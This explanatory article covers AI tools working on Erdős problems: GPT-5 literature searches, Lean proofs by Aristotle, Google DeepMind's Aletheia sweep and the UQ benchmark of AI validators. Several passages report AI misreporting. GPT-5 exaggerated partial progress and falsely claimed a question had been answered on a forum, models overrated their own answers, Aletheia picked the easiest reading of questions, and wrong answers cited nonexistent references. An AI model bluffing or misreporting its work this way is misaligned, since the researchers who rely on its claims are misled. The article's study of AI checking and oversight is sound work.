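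Someone also had to check that the theorem applied. log|f(z)| is minus infinity wherever f(z) = 0, so if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" excluded that value, its theorem would not cover functions with zeros. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to passages showing that the definition allowed it. The model later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

Other solutions were obscure for different reasons. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the paper's review in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical literature, does not mention it. Most of the argument behind the comment is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

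In one case GPT-5 had to add a step. A weaker form of problem 750 asks for a graph that needs infinitely many colours, but in which any m vertices include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no edges among them, for a fixed small ε. GPT-5 found a paper with a graph in which any m vertices include (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no edges inside either group. The larger group has at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices, which is more than (1/2 − ε)m. GPT-5 supplied this argument unprompted. The argument is very easy, but it isn't in the paper, so even in this project finding a solution was not entirely separate from working one out.

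### A false claim about a useful search

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". This understates the work needed to connect the 1984 paper with problem 515. It also blames the wrong party, since GPT-5 had supplied the references and Weil presented the solutions as new.

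Marcus's criticism that people repeated an extraordinary claim without checking it is better. Checking would have been easy because Sellke, who worked at the same company as Weil, knew where the solutions came from, and Bloom could have explained the label.

The search itself was valuable. In the same exchange, Bloom called the model's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". Mathematicians waste effort on problems that someone has already solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before discovering that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had settled it.

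Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and that GPT-5 never falsely claimed to have found a correct one, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. They ran the search themselves, partly with OpenAI's internal tools, but anyone can look up the ten papers. GPT-5 was less reliable in another case from the same paper, in which two computer scientists recount asking it about a problem on error-correcting codes. It falsely told them that one of them had already asked the question on a public forum and received an answer.

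The November paper also claims one partly new result, and this claim was true, though more modest than the one in Weil's post. Sawhney and Sellke settled problem 848 using an idea from GPT-5 together with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

### What the label "open" records

By December 2025, the page for each open problem on Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, carried a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". In the site's FAQ, Bloom answers "No" to whether the database is up to date and tells readers not to assume that a problem listed as "unsolved" is in fact unsolved. Sawhney and Sellke define the label practically, as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

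The label is therefore a noisy ground truth for whether a solution is new, even when the solution is correct. One can make a rough estimate of the noise. By February 2026, Scientific American reported, AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly through literature search. The list had 685 open problems at the end of October. If "mostly" means that at least 50 of the 100 had complete solutions in the literature, then about 7% of the "open" labels were already wrong in October. (In Google DeepMind's frozen random sample of 100 open statements, which dates from later, the figure so far is three.)

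An error rate of 7% across the list understates the effect on a test of AI systems, because the errors are concentrated among the problems on which the systems succeed. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemini model on 700 problems labelled open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so nine of the 13 problems with a full solution (69%) had already been solved. This makes sense because a problem that someone once solved in passing is likely to be easier than one that has resisted many attempts, and the old solution may have been in the model's training data.

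Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, also mistook a solved problem for an open one at Christmas 2025. Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333 and wrote that, as far as they knew, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved on its own before humans did. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977.

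When later findings change whether a result counts as new, they nearly always show that it was already known, so counting AI discoveries on the day they are announced will tend to give too high a total. Searching the literature first reduces this bias. After the October episode, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting AI literature searches that had found no solution on the problem pages, which Sawhney and Sellke describe as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. But a search can miss a paper for the same reasons that the paper was obscure. Even the person who sets a problem may overlook earlier work. When eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems in February 2026 with problems from their own unpublished work, one of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had forgotten a partial proof on an archived copy of his website.

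If overseers only have to judge whether a proof is correct, wrongly labeling a problem "open" doesn't affect the kernel's verdict. But the error can still spoil the test if an AI overseer saw the old solution in training, because the overseer would then be comparing the proof with a known answer instead of judging an unfamiliar argument.

### Tao's record of AI contributions

Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public page that tracks what AI tools have contributed to the Erdős problems. The page has separate categories for solutions that an AI system produced largely by itself, solutions that people and AI systems worked out together, literature searches, and formalizations of existing proofs. It also distinguishes full solutions from partial ones and notes when a later search has turned up earlier work proving the same or a similar result. Under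 this scheme, the ten results of October 2025 are literature searches rather than new proofs.

The page includes a warning against treating its entries as a score, partly because, as Bloom also argued, the problems differ so much in difficulty. Tao thought that, among the early entries, the more an AI system had done by itself, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. Many of the fully autonomous solutions were short applications of standard techniques, and often someone then found a very similar argument in the literature.

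Readers also can't calculate a success rate from the page, because people seldom report failed attempts. Tao returned to this problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The January trial is unusual because the people who ran it said how many problems they had tried. It produced four new solutions from 700 problems, a rate of about 0.6%.

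The third caveat is that nobody has searched the literature thoroughly for most of the problems, so earlier solutions may still turn up for entries that have none known now. In the lecture Tao spoke of a "degree of contamination", which suggests that "new" and "already known" are the ends of a scale. At the "already known" end, a model reproduces a published solution. Further along, it combines published results and techniques in a way that may amount to legitimate research. The disputes of 2026 over uncredited ideas in AI proofs belong to this part of the scale. Adamczewski and Bloom add that experts can take considerable time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea or repackages existing work.

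## Erdős problems 707, 124 and 728: accepted proofs that still needed interpretation

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Lean's kernel accepted proofs that AI systems had written about three supposedly open Erdős problems. The proofs differed in how much they achieved, but a score based only on the kernel's acceptance would count them equally. A mathematician had already disproved problem 707's conjecture in 1947. The proof for problem 124 settled an easier question than the one Erdős and three coauthors first asked, and for problem 728 people had to work out what the question was.

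Correctness, fidelity and novelty are separate properties, and the kernel checks only correctness. Fidelity is how well the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, and judging it takes someone who understands that question. A result is novel if nobody had proved it before.

### Problem 707: a conjecture that was false before Erdős posed it

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. The set {1, 2, 4} qualifies, with differences 1, 2 and 3, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2. In arithmetic modulo a whole number v, called the modulus, numbers wrap round at v as hours do on a clock. A perfect difference set modulo v meets the stricter condition that every non-zero remainder is the difference of exactly one ordered pair of members. The set {1, 2, 4} meets this condition modulo 7, because its differences are 1, 2 and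 3 in one order and −1, −2 and −3 in the other, which are 6, 5 and 4 modulo 7.

Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a finite perfect difference set for some modulus. He posed this in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997, and in 1980 he offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample.

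The argument is short given some older results about finite geometries. Suppose B is a perfect difference set containing the five numbers. It must have q + 1 members for some q, and its modulus must be q² + q + 1. Call a remainder x special if 2x is in B. Theorems from the 1940s imply that if q is odd, B contains at most two special remainders. But B contains 1, 2 and 4 and their doubles 2, 4 and 8, so q must be even. The same theory then implies that every member of B is special. Since 8 is in B, so is 16. Then 16 − 13 = 4 − 1, so two different pairs have the difference 3, which contradicts the definition.

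People found this counterexample and its proof. They generated many perfect difference sets by computer and noticed which small Sidon sets never appeared in them. Language models were little help with the mathematics, even after Alexeev and Mixon knew exactly what they had to prove.

Alexeev and Mixon then came across a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall Jr. while looking for evidence about a related conjecture. In a remark after one of the theorems, Hall had pointed out that {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4} does not extend to any finite perfect difference set. The paper therefore contained a disproof 29 years before Erdős first posed the conjecture. It was not obscure, since Richard Guy's book on unsolved problems cites it two sentences before stating the conjecture.

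A reasonably deep literature search at the start of the project had missed Hall's remark. Language models could not find it even when Alexeev and Mixon told them it existed, possibly because a paywall had kept everything after the first page out of the training data. People later began posting on Bloom's site that an AI search had found no earlier solution. Such a report would have been misleading in this case.

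Hall's remark also raised doubts about whether the counterexample was correct, since nobody had treated the problem as solved. Alexeev and Mixon suspected a missing hypothesis or a deeper flaw, and decided to settle the matter in Lean. Neither was a Lean expert, so they had ChatGPT, running GPT-5, write the code. This took about a week of full-time work with substantial overtime, spread over a month. When they asked the model only to state one of the first lemmas, it proved the lemma too. But it then took days to prove that a finite set whose members come in pairs has an even number of members, and its proof is 250 lines long.

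The finished file has more than 6,000 lines, and an ordinary laptop checks it in under half a minute. It confirms both Hall's counterexample and the new one. The paper puts a check mark beside each result that Lean verified, but the mark applies to the theorem, not necessarily to the prose proof below it. For one theorem, the paper gives a short direct proof that Alexeev and Mixon never formalized, because Lean had already verified the theorem by Hall's route.

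That theorem concerns the version of the conjecture for which Erdős offered the money, in which q must be prime. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is already a counterexample to this version. If q may be any whole number, the set does extend, since the powers of 2 from 1 to 256 form a perfect difference set modulo 73, with q = 8. Erdős's wording on this point varied from paper to paper, but {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be extended to a perfect difference set for any modulus, so the conjecture is false whichever restriction he intended.

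Google DeepMind's repository already had a formal version of the conjecture with no restriction on the modulus v, but it accidentally allowed v = 0. In Lean, working modulo 0 means working with the ordinary integers. Every finite Sidon set extends to an infinite perfect difference set of integers, because one can supply each missing difference d by adding two numbers x and x + d, and only finitely many choices of x cause a clash. So the repository's statement was true and fairly easy to prove, while the conjecture it was meant to express is false. A careless reader could have mistaken a Lean proof of that statement for a proof of Erdős's conjecture.

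Alexeev and Mixon noticed the error and added the condition v ≠ 0. They also proved simple facts about their definitions as consistency checks, including that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. Even with the right statement, the final Lean theorem establishes only that the conjecture is false, so a reader has to look further into the file to learn which counterexample the proof uses.

The disproof was therefore correct and faithful, and the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} was new, but Erdős's question had already been answered. *Formalizing Singer Sidon Constructions and Sidon Set Infrastructure in Lean 4* (2026), a later paper, describes the work as rediscovering Hall's counterexample.

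### Problem 124: an easier question than the original

In problem 124, one chooses some different whole numbers as bases, each at least 3. One may then add together powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 9 + 4 + 7. If the bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\frac{1}{d_2-1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ \ge\ 1,$$

is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of this kind? The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just meet the condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

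The difficulty depends on whether the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base, is available. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li published a version in 1996 that excludes it by allowing only the kth and higher powers, for some k of at least 1. The bases must also have no common factor. (If all of them were multiples of 3, every sum would be too.) Erdős restated the problem in two collections that appeared in 1997, shortly after his death, this time with each base also supplying a 1. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the repository's page for the problem, now lists the two versions as separate theorems.

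The 1997 version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, as Terence Tao pointed out in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Suppose the powers are listed from smallest to largest, starting with 1. If each power is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it, then every whole number up to the total is a sum of powers from the list, each used at most once. This works because if the earlier powers can make every sum from 0 to S, adding a power c also makes every sum from c to c + S, and there is no gap as long as c is at most S + 1.

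To apply the criterion, take any coin, worth x. For a base d, let dᵉ be the first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

$$1+d+\cdots+d^{e-1}=\frac{d^e-1}{d-1}\ \ge\ \frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases and using the condition on them gives at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. So every whole number, including the small ones, is a sum of the required kind.

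The argument fails for the 1996 version, which uses the bases 3, 4 and 7 and leaves out the three 1s. There the same estimate guarantees only x − 4, which is not enough to rule out gaps. According to Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems*, that version still appeared to be open in December 2025.

Alexeev had given the formal statement of the easier version to Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic that searches for Lean proofs. Aristotle had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It can also expose faulty statements. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's paper on the system, reports that the system found counterexamples to four exercises in a Lean textbook by Tao. One Friday night in late November, Alexeev picked several open Erdős problems by hand and started Aristotle on them. The next morning, an email reported that it had solved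 problem 124. Aristotle had found the argument and written it in Lean, and nobody had supplied any of the mathematics, unlike with problem 707.

*Formal Conjectures* records that the formal statement had its own flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis in the initial version. A proof that relied on this hypothesis might have covered only part of the question. Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the same argument also proves the statement without it. This was lucky for the person checking the result, because although it is easy to find out whether a proof uses a hypothesis, somebody first has to notice that the hypothesis shouldn't be there.

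People disagreed about how much the result meant. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, wrote that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute." Thomas Bloom agreed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. But in Nguyễn's thread on the Lean community's chat server, Bloom said the problem was about as hard as those in mathematical competitions, where AI systems had already done well. Bloom suspected it might even have appeared in one, in which case a solution could have been in the training data.

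Bloom also objected to the idea that the problem had resisted mathematicians for nearly 30 years. As far as Bloom knew, nobody had seriously tried it, and Bloom had only written it on the site and moved on. Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the harder problem in 1997, though Bloom called this pure speculation and mentioned some weak evidence against it. The easy argument does not appear in the 1996 paper, which suggests that its four authors had overlooked it.

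Alexeev accepted that the solution was simple and that Erdős had probably intended a different problem, but thought the discussion undervalued the proof. Alexeev called it a proof from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. In Nguyễn's thread, Kevin Buzzard took the proof's brevity as a sign that the result would not carry over to most interesting problems, which are unlikely to have very short solutions. James Hanson replied that no theorem guarantees this, and that even Fermat's Last Theorem might have an elementary three-page proof that nobody has found.

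Bloom's and Alexeev's views are compatible, since a proof can be both beautiful and easy. A record of failed attempts would help most in judging the difficulty, but there isn't one. Joseph Myers observed in the same thread that a problem may count as unsolved merely because nobody who thought about it knew the key result. Problem 124 fits that description well. Aristotle found a neat argument that the people who had looked at the problem had missed, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on problems that specialists have worked on for years.

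Problem 481 had a similar result a few days later. Kevin Barreto proved it by hand, and Aristotle then proved it independently from the formal statement. Someone later found that David Klarner had settled it in 1982. Nobody in these discussions produced an earlier proof of the easier version of 124, so its solution may be new in the narrow sense that no one had written it down.

### Problem 728: reconstructing the question

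The factorial n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a!·b! always divides n!. In 1975 Erdős, Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus asked, in effect, how large the excess k = a + b − n can be if a!·b! only has to divide n!·k!. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give k = 2, and 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440.

Read literally, the question is trivial. If b = n, then k = a, so both sides equal a!·n! and the excess can be arbitrarily large. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* notes that the version on Bloom's site was trivial because it put no upper limit on the excess. People on the site's forum had to reconstruct what Erdős had meant, and they settled on an excess of about the size of log n. In their version, the question is whether, for any constants C₁ < C₂, the excess can lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n while a and b stay well away from 0 and n.

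The wording on the site was still vague when Barreto posted a proof on January 4, 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had found an argument in prose, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), the proof settled one reading of the question, but forum participants agreed, after discussing what Erdős had intended, that it was only a partial result. On January 5 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version that the forum now regarded as the real problem, and it answered yes. By January 6 Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version.

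The kernel accepted the first proof, but people rejected it as a full solution because it didn't answer the question they cared about. They could tell this from the statement without following every step of the argument. This is only mildly encouraging for scalable oversight, because several of the people involved were expert number theorists who could probably have solved the problem themselves.

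Some forum participants at first thought the second proof had used a person's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao publicly supported describing the result as autonomous. Barreto had still chosen the problem and told the model which version to aim for. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto and Liam Price had also learned to present a problem to GPT-5.2 as easier than it was, because the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Tao's phrase "more or less autonomously" seems about right.

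The argument looks for solutions of a special form, with b = m, a = m + k and n = 2m. The condition then becomes that one binomial coefficient divides another:

$$\binom{m+k}{k}\ \text{divides}\ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

One can test this separately for each prime p. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides the right-hand side is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In the example above, m = 3 and k = 2, so the left-hand side is 10 and the right-hand side is 20. Adding 3 to itself in base 2 produces two carries, and 2 divides 20 exactly twice.

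So the proof needs an m whose doubling produces many carries in base p for every prime p up to 2k. Larger primes never cause a problem. The chosen m must also avoid the rare case in which one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of one of these small primes. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail either requirement and shows that, for large M, at least one value is left. Taking larger and larger M then gives infinitely many solutions.

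The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's prose version contained minor errors, which Aristotle repaired while formalizing it. The kernel therefore checked the repaired argument, and that check doesn't automatically cover later retellings. Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the Lean proof, and Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn it back into prose. ChatGPT wrote a large part of the text, so Sothanaphan checked it by hand and added a table matching its lemmas to the Lean file.

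KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found older solutions to problems that AI systems had supposedly been first to solve, searched the literature and found none for this problem. Similar results did turn up, however. In 2015 Carl Pomerance used Kummer's theorem to show that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides the binomial coefficient 2n choose n for almost all n. The new proof lets k grow with n and has a more complicated divisor, but it uses the same behaviour of digits.

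When forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied on January 11 that modifying the 2015 argument would give a similar result, and then wrote a note doing so. The note proves more than problem 728 required. For almost all m, it allows any k up to exp(0.8√(log m)), which eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log m. Tao had already observed that the AI systems' argument also extends to gaps of this general size, with a smaller constant, and Sothanaphan later matched Pomerance's constants with help from ChatGPT. Pomerance's quick adaptation of an old proof suggests that the problem could have been solved years earlier. It had probably stayed open because nobody had asked the right question of someone who knew the method.

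On January 10 and 11, AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401. People then noticed that small modifications of the argument for 728 solve both. A count of solved problems would include all three, but their solutions share most of their mathematical content.

Tao called the solution of 728 a milestone and a sign of a real increase in what AI tools could do. Like other recent AI solutions, it used existing methods. Tao pointed out that the problem's faulty wording helped explain why there was no earlier literature on it. The lack of literature is therefore especially weak evidence that the problem was hard. According to The Decoder, Tao estimated at the time that AI tools could solve only one or two percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

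Tao was more interested in how quickly people had used AI tools to write and rewrite explanations of the proof. Writing even one readable manuscript by hand takes considerable effort. Tao still found an early version "somewhat clunky" but, after a few rounds of revision, considered the text close to an acceptable standard for a research paper.

| Problem | Proof correct? | Question as intended? | Result new? |
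|---|---|---|---|
| 707 | Yes, for both Hall's counterexample and the new one | Yes, after Alexeev and Mixon excluded v = 0 | The set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} was new, but Hall had disproved the conjecture in 1947 |
| 124 | Yes, and without the unintended hypothesis | It matches Erdős's wording from 1997, but probably not what he meant | Nobody cited an earlier proof of this version, but it follows quickly from Brown's criterion |
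| 728 | Yes, after Aristotle repaired minor errors | Yes, as the forum reconstructed it; the first attempt was only partial | Apparently, though the method is close to Pomerance's from 2015 |

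## Prose answers to open questions, judged by AI checkers and experts

Lean's kernel could at least settle whether the proofs for problems 707, 124 and 728 were correct. Most AI answers to open questions are in prose, so somebody has to judge their correctness too. In two trials, AI checkers judged the answers first, and people then reviewed answers the checkers had approved. One trial covered the Erdős problems, and the other covered unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. In both, most of the approved answers that people reviewed were wrong.

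### Aletheia's sweep of 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, the AI system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It works entirely in prose. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. All three run on Gemini, so the system checks its own work.

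Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, explain why this can still help. They noticed that when a model judges a finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it, it often recognizes flaws it missed while writing. They suggest this happens because training may reward bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning acts as misleading evidence for its own conclusion.

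From December 2 to 9, 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. A companion paper by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gives the count at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier approved | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as correct or incorrect | 200 |
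| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| New results, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

The 12 answers missing from the third row were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

Of 200 answers approved by the verifier, 63 were technically correct, a precision of 31.5%. If the answer must also address the intended question, 13 were correct, and precision falls to 6.5%. Depending on how the ambiguous answers are counted, the first figure could be between 30% and 35%, and the second between 6% and 12%. Only 2% of the graded answers contained a new result.

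Aletheia did far better on problems with known answers. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it returned 29 solutions with 96% accuracy. On PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. These tests used a January 2026 Gemini model, which the team describes as substantially stronger than the November 2025 model used in the sweep, and this accounts for part of the difference.

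But precision would fall on harder problems even if the verifier stayed just as good. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a verifier approves 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions it checks are correct, 90% of the approved ones will be correct. If only 5% are correct, the figure drops to 32%, because wrong solutions far outnumber correct ones. Repeated revision can make this worse, since each rewrite gives a wrong solution another chance to pass. With five independent chances at 10% each, about 41% of wrong solutions would get through. So a verifier's precision on solved problems is a poor guide to its precision on open ones, unless we also know how often the solver is right.

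The sweep cannot show how many correct solutions the verifier rejected, because people graded only the solutions it approved and nobody reviewed the attempts on the other 488 problems.

### Fifty correct answers to unintended questions

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Some problem statements had subtle faults that came from the website or from Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. Bloom's site explains its conventions, such as which of two operations "convolution" refers to, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations.

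The 6.5% figure therefore includes both errors of judgement and errors caused by missing information. A verifier without information about which convention applies can't reliably reject an answer that uses the wrong one. But better prompts would probably not have fixed everything, because Feng and colleagues also found that the model tends to choose whichever interpretation makes an ambiguous question easiest, even when an expert would see at once that it wasn't the intended one.

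Sometimes the experts themselves needed help. Problem 75 asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours but whose finite subgraphs all contain large sets of vertices with no edges among them. Aletheia found a correct solution to this nontrivial question in the literature. Outside experts then told the team that the problem should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted this condition, though he included it in two other papers. The team removed the problem from its list of successes.

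Problem 654, one of the four new results, also depends on a missing condition. The question is whether, for any n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one of the points must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half of the points on each axis, at (0, ±3ᵏ) and (±2ʲ, 0), where k and j each run through the same m positive whole numbers, so n = 4m. Each point on the vertical axis is equally far from (2ʲ, 0) and (−2ʲ, 0), so the 2m points on the horizontal axis give only m distances. The other 2m − 1 points on the vertical axis add at most 2m − 1 more, for a total of less than 3n/4. The same count works for points on the horizontal axis.

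No four of the points lie on a circle. A circle meets each axis at most twice, so four points on a circle would have to include two from each axis. By an elementary theorem about intersecting lines and circles, a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2.

This fully answers the question on Bloom's site. But in two other places Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, and here half of the points do. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that version too, but its answer was wrong, so the team counted the result as partial. The AI verifier had approved the whole response, including the wrong part. It also approved all of Aletheia's response to problem 1040, which answered the first of two questions correctly but got the second wrong by misapplying a published theorem.

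### Where the experts' time went

The team did not have enough specialists to read 212 answers carefully. By about December 21, mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas had cut the list to 27, accepting that quick judgements would be less reliable. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outsiders where a solution was correct but might not be new. Feng and colleagues don't say how many hours this took, but they credit 18 people with mathematical contributions to the paper. People had to review 53 approved answers for each new result.

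Surprisingly, finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem was the longest and hardest step, more so than checking the proofs. The team at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell to four as people found earlier work. Feng and colleagues argue that claims about AI "accelerating science" tend to leave out this work, along with the time people spend on wrong answers and on subtle errors in mostly correct ones.

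After the paper was public, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's forum, pointed out that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 was the same as one he had posted on November 20, 2025, on the page for a nearly identical problem. The logs showed that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. In one of the last changes, the team reclassified the result as an independent rediscovery.

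Most other cases are harder to settle, because the logs record which pages Aletheia opened but not what the model had absorbed in training. Feng and colleagues call the risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit or any visible sign of copying. Their clearest suspected case is problem 1089, which a remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already answered. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the sequel. For problem 397, the earlier source was a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. One of the test's questions, which a commenter had called "too easy", was almost identical to Aletheia's solution.

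This matters for any test that treats a new proof as evidence of reasoning ability. The team thinks it plausible that people had already discovered even the four remaining results, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but never considered them worth publishing.

To see what Aletheia's design contributed, the team gave the 13 problems on which Aletheia had succeeded to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model and about twice as much computing power. Deep Think solved eight. On four of the five it failed, Aletheia had only found a published solution, so most of Aletheia's advantage in this small sample came from finding papers. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the team tested Deep Think only on problems where Aletheia had succeeded.

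### When experts disagree about a proof

Problem 1051 was the most substantial of the new results. It concerns whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < … that eventually stay above c^(2ⁿ) for some c > 1, and asks whether

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{a_n a_{n+1}}$$

must be irrational. The answer is yes. Suppose the sum were a fraction with denominator q. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers, and let Rₙ be what remains of the sum from the nth term on. The denominator of every earlier term divides Pₙ, so q·Pₙ·Rₙ is a positive whole number, and Rₙ is at least 1/(q·Pₙ).

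According to the proof, this implies that the numbers grow steadily, with aₙ roughly L^(2ⁿ) for some L > 1. Then Pₙ is roughly L^(2·2ⁿ), because the exponents 2ⁿ, 2ⁿ⁻¹, 2ⁿ⁻² and so on add up to about 2·2ⁿ. But Rₙ is roughly its first term, 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), which is about L^(−3·2ⁿ). For large n, Rₙ is therefore smaller than 1/(q·Pₙ), a contradiction.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to this problem. At an important step, the answer relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four graders considered this standard enough, and the fifth thought it too unrigorous. They still disagreed after debating it, so for this problem the paper prints a proof from a different run. Kevin Barreto, one of the paper's coauthors, has since formalized the solution in Lean. That settles whether the result is true, but not whether the original answer should have passed.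 (Seven experts later split five to two over one of Aletheia's answers in First Proof, the eleven mathematicians' challenge of February 2026.)

The graders also accepted answers with small errors. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 cites a theorem that the team could not find, with exponents that differ from those in the closest published result. The argument still works with the published exponents, so the team corrected the citation and counted the answer, as a mathematician refereeing a paper might well do. But the AI verifier had missed the false citation. A grader who rejected any answer with such an error would have counted fewer than 63 as technically correct.

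### UQ: unanswered questions from Stack Exchange

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for "Unsolved Questions", extends the idea beyond mathematics. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague or easy, and people chose the final 500.

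Most of the questions are about mathematics and science. One of the most popular questions on the project's home page (UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*) asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. Others ask about history or programming, or for the title of a science fiction book that someone only partly remembers. As with Erdős problems, some may be unsolved only because nobody capable has tried them.

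The open questions had no answer key, so Nie and colleagues needed a way to screen answers. They expected checking to be easier than answering, and tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with answers supplied by experts. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. Accuracy also rose faster for verdicts than for answers as models got stronger.

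This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 20% of the answers are correct, a judge that rejects every answer will be right 80% of the time. It matters more whether the answers approved by a validator, Nie and colleagues' term for an AI checker, are correct more often than the answers overall.

Nie and colleagues' main validator makes three checks. It guesses the question from the answer and compares the guess with the real question, looks for factual and logical errors, and then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative. They tested this and simpler designs on a sample of 500 answers, of which about 65 (13%) were correct. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

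| Validator | Answers approved | Correct among them | Precision | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three checks repeated three times | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% |
| o3, three checks repeated five times | 61 | 16 | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both approving | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% |

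When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked only whether an answer was right, the answers it approved were correct at close to the 13% rate for all answers, so its approval was almost uninformative. The three repeated checks were informative. More repetition made o3 stricter but not more precise, because it rejected correct answers faster than wrong ones. Even the best combination approved more wrong answers than correct ones and rejected three-quarters of the correct ones.

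With simple prompts, models also overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company. The repeated checks with o3 largely removed this bias. But changing the validator could still change which model appeared best, and each of four models came first under at least one validator. Nie and colleagues therefore decided not to rank models by AI verdicts alone.

### What people found among the approved answers

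The main validator approved at least one model's answer to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Volunteers and specialists managed to check the answers to 91 of these, and by September 2025 they had confirmed a correct answer to ten, or 11%. Six of the ten were in mathematics. Wrong answers often cited references that do not exist, which the validator missed because it did not search the web.

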